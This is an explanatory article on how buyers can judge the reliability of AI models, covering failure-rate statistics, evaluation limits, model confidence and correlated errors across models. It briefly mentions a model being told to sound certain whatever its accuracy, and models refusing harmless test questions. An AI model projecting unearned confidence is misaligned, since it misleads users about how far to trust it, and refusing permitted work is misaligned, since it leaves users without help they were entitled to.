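# Telling Reliable AI Models from Unreliable Ones: Hidden Quality, Evaluation and Certification

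## What a user of several AI models can see, and what reliability means

AI models such as those behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude write text, answer questions and carry out tasks. People increasingly use the results without redoing the work. A model's reliability is, roughly, how consistently it does what people rely on it to do. Models differ in reliability, and buyers cannot easily see the difference. Researchers therefore test models, auditors examine the companies that develop them, and certifiers offer to vouch for them.

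ChatGPT has 1.2 billion users, up from 1 billion two months earlier, according to an interview with OpenAI's Adam Fry quoted by Schwartz (2026) in *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume*. Google's Gemini app has reached 1 billion users, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, gives that as a monthly count. Organisations rely on seven models on average, according to the networking company F5, cited in International Business Times' *The AI World Keeps Shifting* (2026).

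An office that handles commercial contracts might pay for three AI assistants from three vendors (companies that develop a model and offer it under their own name). Staff paste in a contract and ask for a one-page summary. All three assistants write clear, confident English, but one leaves out the liability clause, which sets out who pays if something goes wrong, several times as often as the other two. Staff can't see the omission from the summary alone, because it reads just like the summary of a contract that never had such a clause.

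The office is invented, but *ContractEval* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured something close to its problem. The study gave 19 models the text of 102 real contracts and asked each model to copy out the sentences on a given topic, or to answer "no related clause". When the contract did contain such a clause, GPT-4.1 wrongly reported none 7.1% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4 2.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 1.1%. Yet GPT-4.1 scored highest of the three (0.641) and Gemini 2.5 Pro lowest (0.497) on the study's main measure of correctness, which also counts false alarms and incomplete copying. An office that chose among the three by that score would have picked GPT-4.1, the model most likely to report wrongly that a clause was missing. Vendors have since replaced all three models, and copying out sentences is different from summarising, so the figures are weak evidence about today's products.

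Leaving one clause out of a contract can create a large liability. *Better Call CLAUSE* (2025), another test of models on contracts, cites a dispute involving the Greate Bay Hotel & Casino, in which a contract lacked a waiver of consequential damages (indirect losses such as lost profits). The resulting liability was $14.5 million, more than twenty times the contract's fee.

### What the office can observe

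The office can see each assistant's price, speed, style and model name, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 Carbon or Claude Fable 5.2. It can also look up scores that vendors and outside testers publish. Very little of this information bears on liability clauses, though all of it has some use. Style is probably the worst guide. *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency* (2026) examines clauses that language models drafted, and its examples of bad ones include "Provider shall not be liable for any damages under any circumstances." The sentence is tidy and sounds like a lawyer wrote it, but it has no exception for fraud, and a court might well refuse to enforce it.

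The office does not know what material the vendor trained the model on, what instructions the vendor places ahead of the user's text, or whether the model behind the name has changed since last month. The vendor knows these things and could disclose them, but even the vendor does not know how often the model fails on the office's own contracts. MIT News' *How to assess a general-purpose AI model's reliability before it's deployed* explains that the makers of a general-purpose model train it without knowing all the tasks people will later use it for. Finding the failure rate requires running this office's contracts through the model and checking the results.

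Buyers also don't know some facts that they could find out. In VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026), 27% of the enterprises that answered could not say with confidence which of their models were open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them.

The software around AI models makes them look more alike than they are. An engineer can often replace one model with another by changing a single line of code. Yet *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports that 70% of survey respondents whose companies had swapped a model inside a working application needed a few weeks or more of extra engineering, while 13% said it took almost no effort. The survey measured labour, not failures, so it shows only that models that work with the same code are not interchangeable in use.

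### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and outputs a probability for each token that might come next. A program picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the function again, until the answer is complete. The model's weights, which are billions of numbers, determine what the function computes. Training adjusts them little by little, at first so that the model predicts existing text better, and later so that its answers score higher with human raters or on automatic checks.

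Two identical requests can get different answers mainly because the model picks tokens by probability. Suppose that, where the liability clause belongs, the model assigns a 97% probability to tokens that begin to describe it and 3% to tokens that move on to the next topic. Out of a hundred identical requests, about three summaries will skip the clause at that point, and the sentences that follow will still read smoothly.

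An operator can remove this element of chance by always taking the most probable token, but some variation remains. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) did this wherever the vendor offered the setting, and in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* they attribute the remaining variation to computer arithmetic. Computers round at each step, so the order in which numbers are added can affect the total. A machine that keeps three digits gets 100 from 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 if it works from left to right, and 101 if it adds the two small numbers first. On a shared server, the order can depend on how many other requests arrive at the same moment. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one is chosen, and the answers diverge from there.

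Even an engineer with access to all of a model's weights cannot look up whether it will drop a liability clause, because nobody wrote a rule about liability clauses. How the model handles them depends on the combined effect of billions of weights, many of which are also used in unrelated tasks, and varies with the wording of the contract and the instructions. Researchers can trace some of these computations, but they cannot calculate from the weights how often the model will fail at a given task. To find out, someone has to run the model many times and count the failures.

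### Reliability, capability, accuracy and safety

Engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability that a system performs its intended function without failure, for a stated period and under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues doubt that this definition applies directly to AI agents, which are models that act through software tools. Nobody has settled what counts as a failure for an agent, what mix of requests it will receive, or what conditions it will run under.

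Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, ran into similar trouble with the simpler question of whether an AI system works at all. Fitness for the intended use is an incomplete test because some intended uses are impossible, such as inferring criminality from a face. Meeting the vendor's claims is also incomplete, because the vendor may have claimed too little to solve the buyer's problem. Meeting the expectations of everyone concerned is too broad, because it brings in most of AI ethics.

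Naming a use in the definition removes much of the difficulty. Reliability is how consistently a model does what people rely on it to do across repeated tries, varied inputs and time, taking into account how severe its failures are. The failure rate is the share of uses of a stated kind in which the model fails. The office can define a failure as a summary that omits or misstates a liability clause, the uses as summarizing the contracts it handles, and the conditions as one particular model with one set of instructions.

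Capability, by contrast, is the best a model can do. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test by Google researchers, separates the two. It has 136 groups of four closely related questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The researchers put every question to 18 models six times. From the answers, they estimated how often a model succeeds on a single try, at least once in sixteen tries spread over a group, and on all sixteen.

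| Model | At least one of 16 tries succeeds | A single try succeeds | All 16 tries succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 100.0% | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 100.0% | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 100.0% | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.3% | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The four models are practically equal in capability. Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points in average single-try accuracy, and by 29.4 points when every try must succeed. Ordinary work should produce fewer failures, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed. They also counted refusals as failures, reasoning that the questions were harmless. Without its refusals, Claude Opus 5.5 would have scored 67.4% instead of 63.0%.

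Rabanser and colleagues grant that a model that is always right would also be reliable, but deny that this helps with any existing model. Two models with the same accuracy can fail quite differently, one on a fixed set of tasks and the other on a different set each time. Across 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, they found that accuracy rose much faster than reliability, and that smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. The last column is useful even if, as a sceptic could argue, it only magnifies differences in accuracy. Between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, single-try accuracy in the Google test rose from 96.8% to 97.8%, while the all-sixteen figure rose from 83.4% to 92.4%, an improvement that a buyer comparing only accuracy scores would hardly have noticed.

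Average accuracy also counts every failure equally. Rabanser and colleagues describe two file-management agents that each complete 80% of their tasks. One sometimes puts a file in the wrong folder, and the other sometimes permanently deletes documents. Weighting failures by severity distinguishes the two agents, and in that narrow sense safety is part of reliability.

In its wider sense, safety concerns whether a model causes or assists harm at all, and a model can be safe in this sense without being reliable, or the reverse. A model that refuses every request harms few people but can't be relied on for help, while one that helps a fraudster flawlessly every time is reliable but unsafe. Trustworthiness is broader still and includes fairness, transparency, accountability and privacy. For example, an assistant that never misses a clause in a client's contracts might still violate the client's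 privacy by exposing them to strangers.

### Predictable errors and errors without warning

Suppose the office summarises 500 contracts a year. One assistant misses every liability clause in a schedule at the back of a contract, but none in the main text. If 25 contracts have their liability clause in a schedule, its failure rate is 5%. Another assistant misses ten clauses a year, or 2%, with no pattern.

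The erratic assistant is more reliable by failure rate. But an office that has noticed the trouble with schedules can read those 25 schedules itself and miss nothing. With the erratic assistant, it must check all 500 contracts or accept ten gaps without knowing where they are. Safety engineers also prefer systems that fail in known ways.

That does not make a predictable error a form of reliability. One of the consistency scores that Rabanser and colleagues use gives the same mark to a task that fails five times out of five as to one that succeeds every time. This makes sense for measuring repeatability, and it is why they combine that score with others. The assistant that overlooks schedules is unreliable for contracts in general but reliable for their main text, so the office can use it for that narrower job. The predictability also helps only if someone has found the pattern. An office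 that has not found it gets 25 gaps a year instead of ten.

The harm an erratic assistant can do depends on who reads its output. Rabanser and colleagues argue that unpredictable failures on one task in ten may be tolerable when an agent assists a person, but not when it works alone. In one of their cases, Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline's policy did not allow this, but nothing in the answer signalled doubt. A tribunal held the airline responsible.

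If a model warned users when its answer was likely to be wrong, much of the problem would disappear. MIT News quotes Navid Azizan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, as saying that "models that know when they are wrong are more useful". Rabanser and colleagues asked models to rate their own confidence after each task. Recent models' ratings match their overall success rate better than older models' ratings did, but on a test of general assistant work they are no better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

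Real models make both kinds of error. In the Google test, roughly half of the shortfall from a perfect all-sixteen score came from questions a model got wrong on all six tries, and half from questions it got right on some tries and wrong on others.

### Evaluation, audit, certification and accreditation

The office could check a few hundred summaries by hand, but most buyers will not, and they depend on other people's checks. Four terms used for these checks are easy to confuse. An evaluation is a planned test of a model's behaviour on chosen tasks, scored by a stated rule. An audit is an examination of a developer's model, records or controls against stated criteria, with a report to someone else. Certification is an independent body's formal statement that a product, process or organisation meets a published standard. Accreditation is an authority's recognition that an auditor or certifier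 is competent and impartial.

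## Why trying a model does not show how reliable it is

Most buyers judge an AI model by using it for a while. The office might give each of its three assistants fifty contracts, watch for mistakes and keep the assistant that made the fewest. This would expose an assistant that fails one time in five. The argument that it reveals little about better assistants has four premises:

1. Serious failures are rare compared with the number of tasks one user tries.
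2. Many failures go unnoticed.
3. Fluent, confident writing is a poor sign that an answer is correct.
4. Success on one task predicts success on another less well than people expect.

The argument depends mostly on the first premise, whose consequences follow by arithmetic. The other premises rest on experiments, mostly with models that vendors have since replaced.

### How many tries it takes

Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of tasks, and failures are independent across tasks. The chance of seeing no failure in n tasks is then (1 − p)ⁿ. For 50 tasks, that chance is 61% with a model that fails 1% of the time and 36% with one that fails 2% of the time. If the office initially thought it was equally likely to have either model, 50 summaries without a failure should move it only to odds of about five to three in favour of the better one.

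Trying both models side by side doesn't help much. If each summarises fifty contracts, the better model makes fewer errors in 47% of trials. The two tie in 35%, and the worse model makes fewer errors in 18%.

A run of n tasks without a failure puts a 95% upper bound on a model's failure rate. The bound is the rate p at which such a run would have only a 5% chance of happening, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Fifty summaries without a failure are therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to 6%. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 tries if none fail, or about 4,700 if one does.

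Telling two models apart takes more. If their failure rates are p₁ and p₂, the number of tries needed for each model is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 allows at most a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, which statisticians call 80% power. For rates of 1% and 2%, the formula gives about 2,300 tries of each model. At 500 contracts a year, the office would need more than four years per assistant.

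| Failure rate | Chance of no failure in 50 tasks | Clean tries needed to show the rate is no higher | Tries of each model needed to tell it from one that fails twice as often |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | 29 | 200 |
| 1% | 61% | 300 | 2,300 |
| 0.1% | 95% | 3,000 | 23,500 |
| 0.01% | 99.5% | 30,000 | 235,000 |

Testing both models on the same contracts can reduce the number needed, but only if the models tend to fail on the same contracts. In the best case, where the model with the 1% error rate fails only on contracts that the model with the 2% error rate also gets wrong, about 800 contracts are enough.

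A short trial works well for finding common failures. A model that fails one task in ten will almost certainly fail at least once in a few dozen tries, as the top row of the table shows, and plenty of models are that bad at something. A short trial is less useful once the buyer has ruled out the obviously bad models, or cares about a failure so serious that even one in a thousand is too many, such as an agent deleting a client's documents.

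A user can also test for specific faults they suspect. If the office suspects that an assistant overlooks schedules at the back of contracts, it can give the assistant a handful of contracts with schedules and find the fault in an afternoon. This is a much better use of fifty tries than testing the assistant on whatever work comes in, but it finds only the faults that somebody thought of and doesn't show how often the assistant fails on ordinary work.

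Assuming that the test cases are independent usually makes a trial seem more informative than it is. Fifty contracts from one client share a template and a drafting style, so they may amount to only a few distinct tests. If that client never uses schedules, an assistant that misses every clause in a schedule will still produce fifty perfect summaries.

### The same limit for vehicles

Makers of driverless cars faced this problem earlier. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a study for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock asked how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. In the United States in 2013, crashes killed 32,719 people, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven.

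"Driving to Safety" first applies the clean-run calculation to self-driving cars, counting miles instead of tasks. If R is the probability of driving a mile without a fatality and C is the desired confidence, then the number of fatality-free miles needed is n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R). For 95% confidence and the human fatality rate, n is 275 million miles, which would take a hundred cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

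That is the minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies. To estimate the fatality rate to within 20%, the fleet would have to drive until about 96 deaths had occurred, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles and 400 years. Showing with 80% power that the cars kill 20% fewer people than human drivers do would take 11 billion miles, and showing a 5% improvement would take 215 billion. More frequent events need far less driving. The same fleet could show that it has no more reported crashes than human drivers do by driving 1.6 million miles without a crash, which would take about a month.

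*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that such estimates rely on the bell curve, which is inaccurate when crashes are few, and proposes a method for fleets with zero to ten fatal crashes. The objection is right about small counts, but it hardly affects these results. The 275 million figure doesn't use the bell curve, and the estimates in billions of miles assume dozens of deaths, enough for the bell curve to be a reasonable approximation.

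Ten years later, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has covered almost that first distance. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. In those miles they had about 3 crashes involving serious injury or death, compared with about 58 predicted by Waymo's benchmark for human drivers. For crashes with any reported injury, the figures are roughly 180 and 1,020. Waymo published these numbers itself, but it drew them from crash reports that a federal regulator requires. An outside study, IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, covered about 50 million driverless miles and found a crash rate 68% lower than that of human drivers.

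So pooled experience can reveal a difference in reliability when the difference is large and the event is not too rare. Fatal crashes are so rare that at the end of 2025, after 170.7 million miles, Waymo wrote that it still had not driven enough to detect a statistically significant difference in them. Certainty falls quickly when the data are split. In Austin, where the IIHS sample was small, Waymo's crash rate came out 4% higher than that of human drivers. Waymo also pools the miles driven under many software releases, because separating them would weaken the statistics. Whenever a vendor changes a model, a buyer would likewise have to choose between pooling results across versions and relying on less data.

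The vehicle case suggests that users' combined experience can spare any one user from running 3,000 tests only if someone counts both the failures and the total uses. Waymo knows how many miles its cars have driven, a crash is hard to overlook, and the law requires the company to report it. A popular model handles many times more requests in a day than the number of tests in the bottom row of the table, but nobody knows how many liability clauses AI models dropped last month, or out of how many summaries. Complaints on social media cover only some of the failures and leave out the successes, so they can't be used to calculate a failure rate.

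### Failures that nobody notices

If users catch only half of a model's failures, models that fail on 1% and 2% of tasks appear to fail on 0.5% and 1%. Telling them apart then takes about 4,700 tries of each, twice as many as if users caught every failure. After n tasks with no observed failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is also twice as high, 6/n instead of 3/n. Users can't correct for this because they don't know what share of failures they miss.

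Errors can go uncorrected for a long time even when they harm someone. Raji and colleagues describe MIDAS, an algorithm (not a language model) that Michigan used to detect unemployment benefit fraud, which falsely flagged more than 20,000 cases. One person it flagged, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him. Until then, the state's records listed him as a fraud case rather than a system error, so anyone judging MIDAS by those records would have overrated it.

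Some failures are obvious. When a program crashes or a spreadsheet won't open, the user knows at once that something is wrong, so everyday use is a decent test of a model for this kind of work. But finding a clause missing from a contract summary requires reading the contract, which is the work the summary was meant to save. Economists use the term "credence good" for a product whose quality the buyer cannot fully judge even after using it. A lawyer who checks every summary will find nearly all the omissions, but most people don't use an assistant that way.

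### What readers can tell from an answer

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well people can spot a wrong answer just by reading it. They showed each of 301 participants in the United States 40 questions, each with a language model's answer and explanation, and asked them to estimate the probability that the answer was right. Some participants got multiple-choice questions, ranging from high-school to professional level, answered by GPT-3.5 or PaLM2. Others got trivia questions answered by a small version of GPT-4o.

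The researchers scored these estimates by how often a randomly chosen right answer had received a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1. Participants scored between 0.59 and 0.60, only slightly better than guessing. They also overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions.

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the models write long explanations, short ones, or none. For GPT-3.5, the median lengths were 115, 34 and 9 words. Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Their score for doing so was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

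These results probably exaggerate the problem for a professional reader. Most participants had no expertise in the subjects, and the trivia group was told not to look anything up. The researchers also chose questions that spread the models' confidence evenly from low to high, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. A contract lawyer reading a summary of a familiar kind of agreement should do better than 0.6. But current models make fewer errors that a casual reader would catch, and the errors that remain may well be harder to see.

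*The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a paper on the effects of misjudging an AI system's ability, cites a 2026 experiment in which unreliable AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident.

The style of an answer carries some information. A score of 0.59 is above chance, and a garbled or self-contradictory answer deserves suspicion. Fluency was a more useful signal when only some systems wrote well. All three of the office's assistants write well, so the quality of their prose can't help the office choose among them.

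### From one task to another

Nobody can try a model on every task, so users generalise from the tasks they have seen it do. Someone who has watched an assistant handle a lease well will trust it with a loan agreement. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied these inferences in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, which begins with a case in which the better model does worse in use.

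In one example, a model answers every arithmetic question correctly and nothing else. A second model answers all arithmetic and multivariable calculus questions correctly but fails at single-variable calculus, which people consider easier. A user who sees the first model's limits gives it only arithmetic and gets no errors. A user impressed by the second model may conclude that it can do mathematics in general. If that user asks it equal numbers of all three kinds of question, a third of the answers will be wrong, even though the second model is at least as good as the first on every question.

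The researchers surveyed people to see how they generalise, using questions from 79 tasks in two standard benchmarks. Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. Most randomly chosen pairs of questions led to no revisions, so the researchers steered the survey towards pairs that did. They collected 18,972 judgements and trained a small language model, BERT, to predict them. They compared the predicted judgements with the actual answers of eight models.

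Vafa and colleagues used a score that can give extra weight to trust in wrong answers. For a relaxed user, who relies on a model whenever success seems more likely than failure, GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models (0.569). For a cautious user, who wants to be 99% sure of success, GPT-4 had the worst score (0.379) and the much weaker Alpaca had the best (0.392). They conclude that larger models can give users false confidence where mistakes have serious consequences.

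That conclusion gives the ranking too much weight. In the cautious case, the score is close to people's average doubt about the questions a model gets wrong, so it does not reflect the fact that GPT-4 gets fewer questions wrong in total. The gap between the best and worst scores is also only 0.013. It is more striking that all eight models scored low. On questions that each model went on to fail, people would put its chance of success at around 60%. This overstates how badly an experienced user would predict failures, because the test paired questions at random and most people would have seen just one answer, often to an unrelated question.

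Some of the examples are harder to dismiss. Llama-2, a model from 2023, correctly tracked which positions a group of footballers held after several swaps, then failed a nearly identical puzzle about the same players. It also worked out an economic quantity correctly but got a line of basic arithmetic wrong. Current models would handle both tasks, but in the Google test described earlier, they still sometimes succeeded on one try and failed on another within a group of closely related questions.

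People might learn a model's weak spots with practice, but the evidence is thin. In *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026), participants completed three kinds of task over ten rounds, choosing each time whether to hand the decision to one of ten AI systems. Those who got no information about quality beforehand learned only a little from round to round. They used AI too rarely when bad systems were scarce and too often when they were common. But the experiment simulated a large market in which one purchase reveals little about the next, so someone who uses the same assistant for a year could learn more.

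Experience can also make people trust a reliable model too little. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* cites experiments from 2015 in which people became averse to a forecasting algorithm after watching it work, even when they had seen it outperform a human forecaster. Similarly, in Vafa and colleagues' model of human judgement, the chance that someone revises a belief is 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. An office may drop the best of its three assistants because that assistant happened to fail badly once in the first week.

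### Whether a model's own confidence helps

A user who can't judge an answer might reasonably ask the model how sure it is, since a language model assigns probabilities to possible answers, and these carry information about which answers are right. When Steyvers and colleagues scored the models' internal probabilities and the participants' estimates in the same way, the probabilities scored higher, at 0.75 to 0.78 compared with 0.59 to 0.60. However, chat products don't normally display these probabilities, and the models' default explanations didn't convey the information to participants.

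The researchers then had the models open their explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Readers followed the wording closely. In an analysis of only the cases where the wording matched the model's internal probability, readers became better at estimating the model's accuracy and at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers did not improve, because they mostly lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. They accepted the model's answer in 82% of cases. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

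The experiment's phrases affected readers whether or not the phrases matched anything inside the model. A vendor could therefore raise users' trust by instructing its model to sound certain, and users could not detect this from the words alone.

Calibration and discrimination are easy to confuse. A model is calibrated if its confidence ratings match its success rate over many answers, so that it is right about 80% of the time when it gives a rating of 80%. The usual measure of calibration, expected calibration error, groups answers by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. A model discriminates well if it gives right answers higher ratings than wrong ones. An assistant that attaches "98% sure" to each of 500 summaries and gets 490 of them right is perfectly calibrated, but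 no one can use its ratings to find the ten it got wrong. The ratings that Rabanser and colleagues collected from recent models have much the same weakness.

Better discrimination between right and wrong answers would make checking more efficient. Suppose ten of the 500 summaries are wrong and the office has time to reread 100. Rereading 100 at random would catch two of the errors on average. If the confidence scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, rereading the 100 least trusted by a reader as good as the participants above would catch three. Choosing the 100 by internal probabilities as informative as those of the three models would catch five or six, which would still leave four or five errors in the files.

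Asking a model to state a number in words may be much less informative. In *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026), GPT-4.1 estimated the probability that learners would get each step of a task right. Its estimates were fairly stable, with a correlation of about 0.77 between repeated runs, but they were on average 33 percentage points too high in one setting and 47 in another. They also had almost no relation to how the learners performed, with correlations of 0.03 and 0.10. This is indirect evidence because the model was rating other people's work rather than its own, but it shows that a model can give similar estimates each time even when they are uninformative.

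*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) argues that many failures usually studied separately, from invented facts to stereotyped characters in stories, come from a mismatch between a model's confidence and reality, and that standard measures miss much of this mismatch. For agents, a confidence rating on the final answer also comes too late, because an agent repeatedly decides whether to act, look for more evidence, check its work or ask for help. If it is wrongly confident at an early step, it may delete a folder well before it gives a final answer to rate.

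An office that wants to rely on its assistant's confidence ratings has to test them first. It would need perhaps thirty known failures to see whether failures receive lower ratings than successes. If the assistant fails on 2% of summaries, finding thirty failures means checking about 1,500 summaries by hand.

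## What comparing several models' answers can show

Few offices will check 1,500 summaries by hand. An office that already pays for three assistants could more easily ask all three the same question and trust whatever they agree on. This works well only if the assistants' errors are largely independent, so that when one gets a question wrong, the others are no more likely than usual to get it wrong too. In practice, models' errors overlap considerably, so agreement is weaker evidence of a correct answer than it seems.

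### The arithmetic of agreement

Suppose two assistants each check contracts for a liability clause, and each is wrong on 10% of them. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1% (0.1 × 0.1) and both are right on 81%. They therefore agree on 82% of contracts, and about 1.2% of those shared answers (1 in 82) are wrong.

Now suppose that both models are wrong on 6% of contracts. Each is then wrong alone on 4%, and both are right on the remaining 86%. They agree on 92% of contracts, and about 6.5% of those agreed answers (6 in 92) are wrong. This pair agrees more often than the independent pair, so an office that doesn't know the error rates might well think it's the better pair.

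Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for the general case. If the two error rates are p₁ and p₂ and the correlation between the errors is ρ, then

share of questions both get wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ × √[p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)]

Independent errors have a correlation of 0. In the example, an overlap of 6% corresponds to a correlation of 0.56.

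When two assistants disagree on a yes/no question, exactly one of them is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. On questions with more possible answers, both may be wrong. If one assistant puts a contract's liability cap at $1 million and the other at $2 million, the actual cap may be $5 million.

Disagreement does help reviewers choose which contracts to check. In the case where the assistants' errors overlap, they disagree on 8 contracts in 100, and those 8 include 4 of the first assistant's 10 errors. Checking 8 contracts at random would find about one of its errors. Checking only the disagreements would miss the other 6 errors, because both assistants give the same wrong answer on those contracts.

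### How far models' errors overlap

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared pairs of models from two public leaderboards on the multiple-choice questions that both models got wrong. On a leaderboard with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the two models picked the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. On the other, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% at random. More accurate models picked the same wrong answer more often, even when they came from different companies.

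In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 more recent models on 305 multiple-choice questions. Models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but a user who doesn't already know the answer can't tell which model to believe.

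The overlap can also be expressed as the number of independent models a group is equivalent to. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. For k models whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the effective number is k / (1 + (k − 1)φ). With nine models and a correlation of 0.39, it is about 2.2. Adding more models with the same correlation cannot raise it above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. When all nine gave the same answer, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent models of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time.

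Kohli's test probably understates how much a user can trust a unanimous answer to a factual question. Kohli deliberately included many items that divided 100 human annotators and counted the majority view as correct, so some of the models' "errors" were opinions that many people shared.

The overlap in models' errors also limits the benefit of combining their numerical estimates. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.59 between different models' errors when they made rough estimates of quantities. At that correlation, estimates from thirty such models together give less information than two independent estimates.

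Asking one model the same question repeatedly is an even weaker check. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers, with 50 tries at each question in each run. The consistency of a model's answers correlated with their correctness in every setting, but weakly. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of tries for about three-quarters of the questions, and 48% of those answers were wrong.

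### Three or more models

With three assistants, even knowing how many misses each pair shares isn't enough to tell how reliable a majority vote or a unanimous answer is. Suppose each assistant misses the liability clause in 10 contracts out of 100, and each pair has 3 misses in common. If all three assistants share the same 3 misses, a majority vote fails on only those 3 contracts, but the wrong answer is unanimous on each. If each pair shares a different 3, unanimous answers are always right, but a majority vote fails on 9 contracts, hardly better than the 10 that a single assistant misses.

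Chen (2026) points out in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that no method that picks one of the models' answers can be right on a question that every model gets wrong. Chen ran 67 models from 21 vendors on 330 mathematics problems, and all 67 failed on 17 of them, or 5.2%. A standard calculation from the pairwise correlations had predicted 2.1%. The count is small, so the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

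### Why the errors overlap

Vendors train their models on much of the same public text, so a mistake that is common on the web can end up in all of them. They also use similar designs and training methods. Some train a new model partly on answers written by an older one, possibly another company's, and the new model can pick up the older one's mistakes along with its skills.

The evidence for these causes is mostly indirect. On the larger leaderboard, Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company picked the same wrong answer about 7 percentage points more often than other pairs, after allowing for accuracy and other features. A shared basic design added about 8 points. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, though the researchers knew of no public connection between them. A common origin would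 explain this match, but it can't be established from the figures alone.

Assistants that search the web can also share a source. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) includes a question about a BBC Hindi report that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors. English-language sources gave 10–12%, and one chatbot answered 10% after finding one of them. Similar substitutions occurred in products from all four vendors in the study.

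Some of the measured overlap comes from the tests themselves. If the answer key is wrong, every model that gives the right answer appears to make the same mistake. Manrique and colleagues examined the five questions that all 15 models missed. They judged one ambiguous and another a matter of contested legal doctrine. A third depended on a document the models had not received.

Choosing assistants from different vendors seems to reduce shared errors only a little. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models on true and false statements, reading each model's verdict from its internal activity as well as from its text. By one internal measure, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. By another internal measure, that share rose slightly. In *Inferred Generative-Process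 Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), groups chosen for diversity gave the same wrong answer slightly less often than equally capable groups, but the difference could have been chance. An accurate model is generally a better choice for a second opinion than an unusual one.

An office can catch some shared errors without knowing the right answers by asking two assistants whether a contract contains a liability clause and, separately, whether it lacks one. If both assistants answer yes to both questions, they are both wrong on the same question. Gorbett and colleagues found that, in written answers, this kind of check exposed 30% to 78% of the false statements that both models accepted. It misses errors that both models make consistently across the two questions.

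### The broadcasters' comparison

Comparing assistants properly requires checking their answers against the facts. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, did this for news in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). The EBU and the BBC organised 22 broadcasters in 18 countries to put 30 common questions to the free versions of four assistants in May and June 2025, and journalists rated 2,709 responses.

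| Assistant | Responses with any significant issue | Responses with a significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

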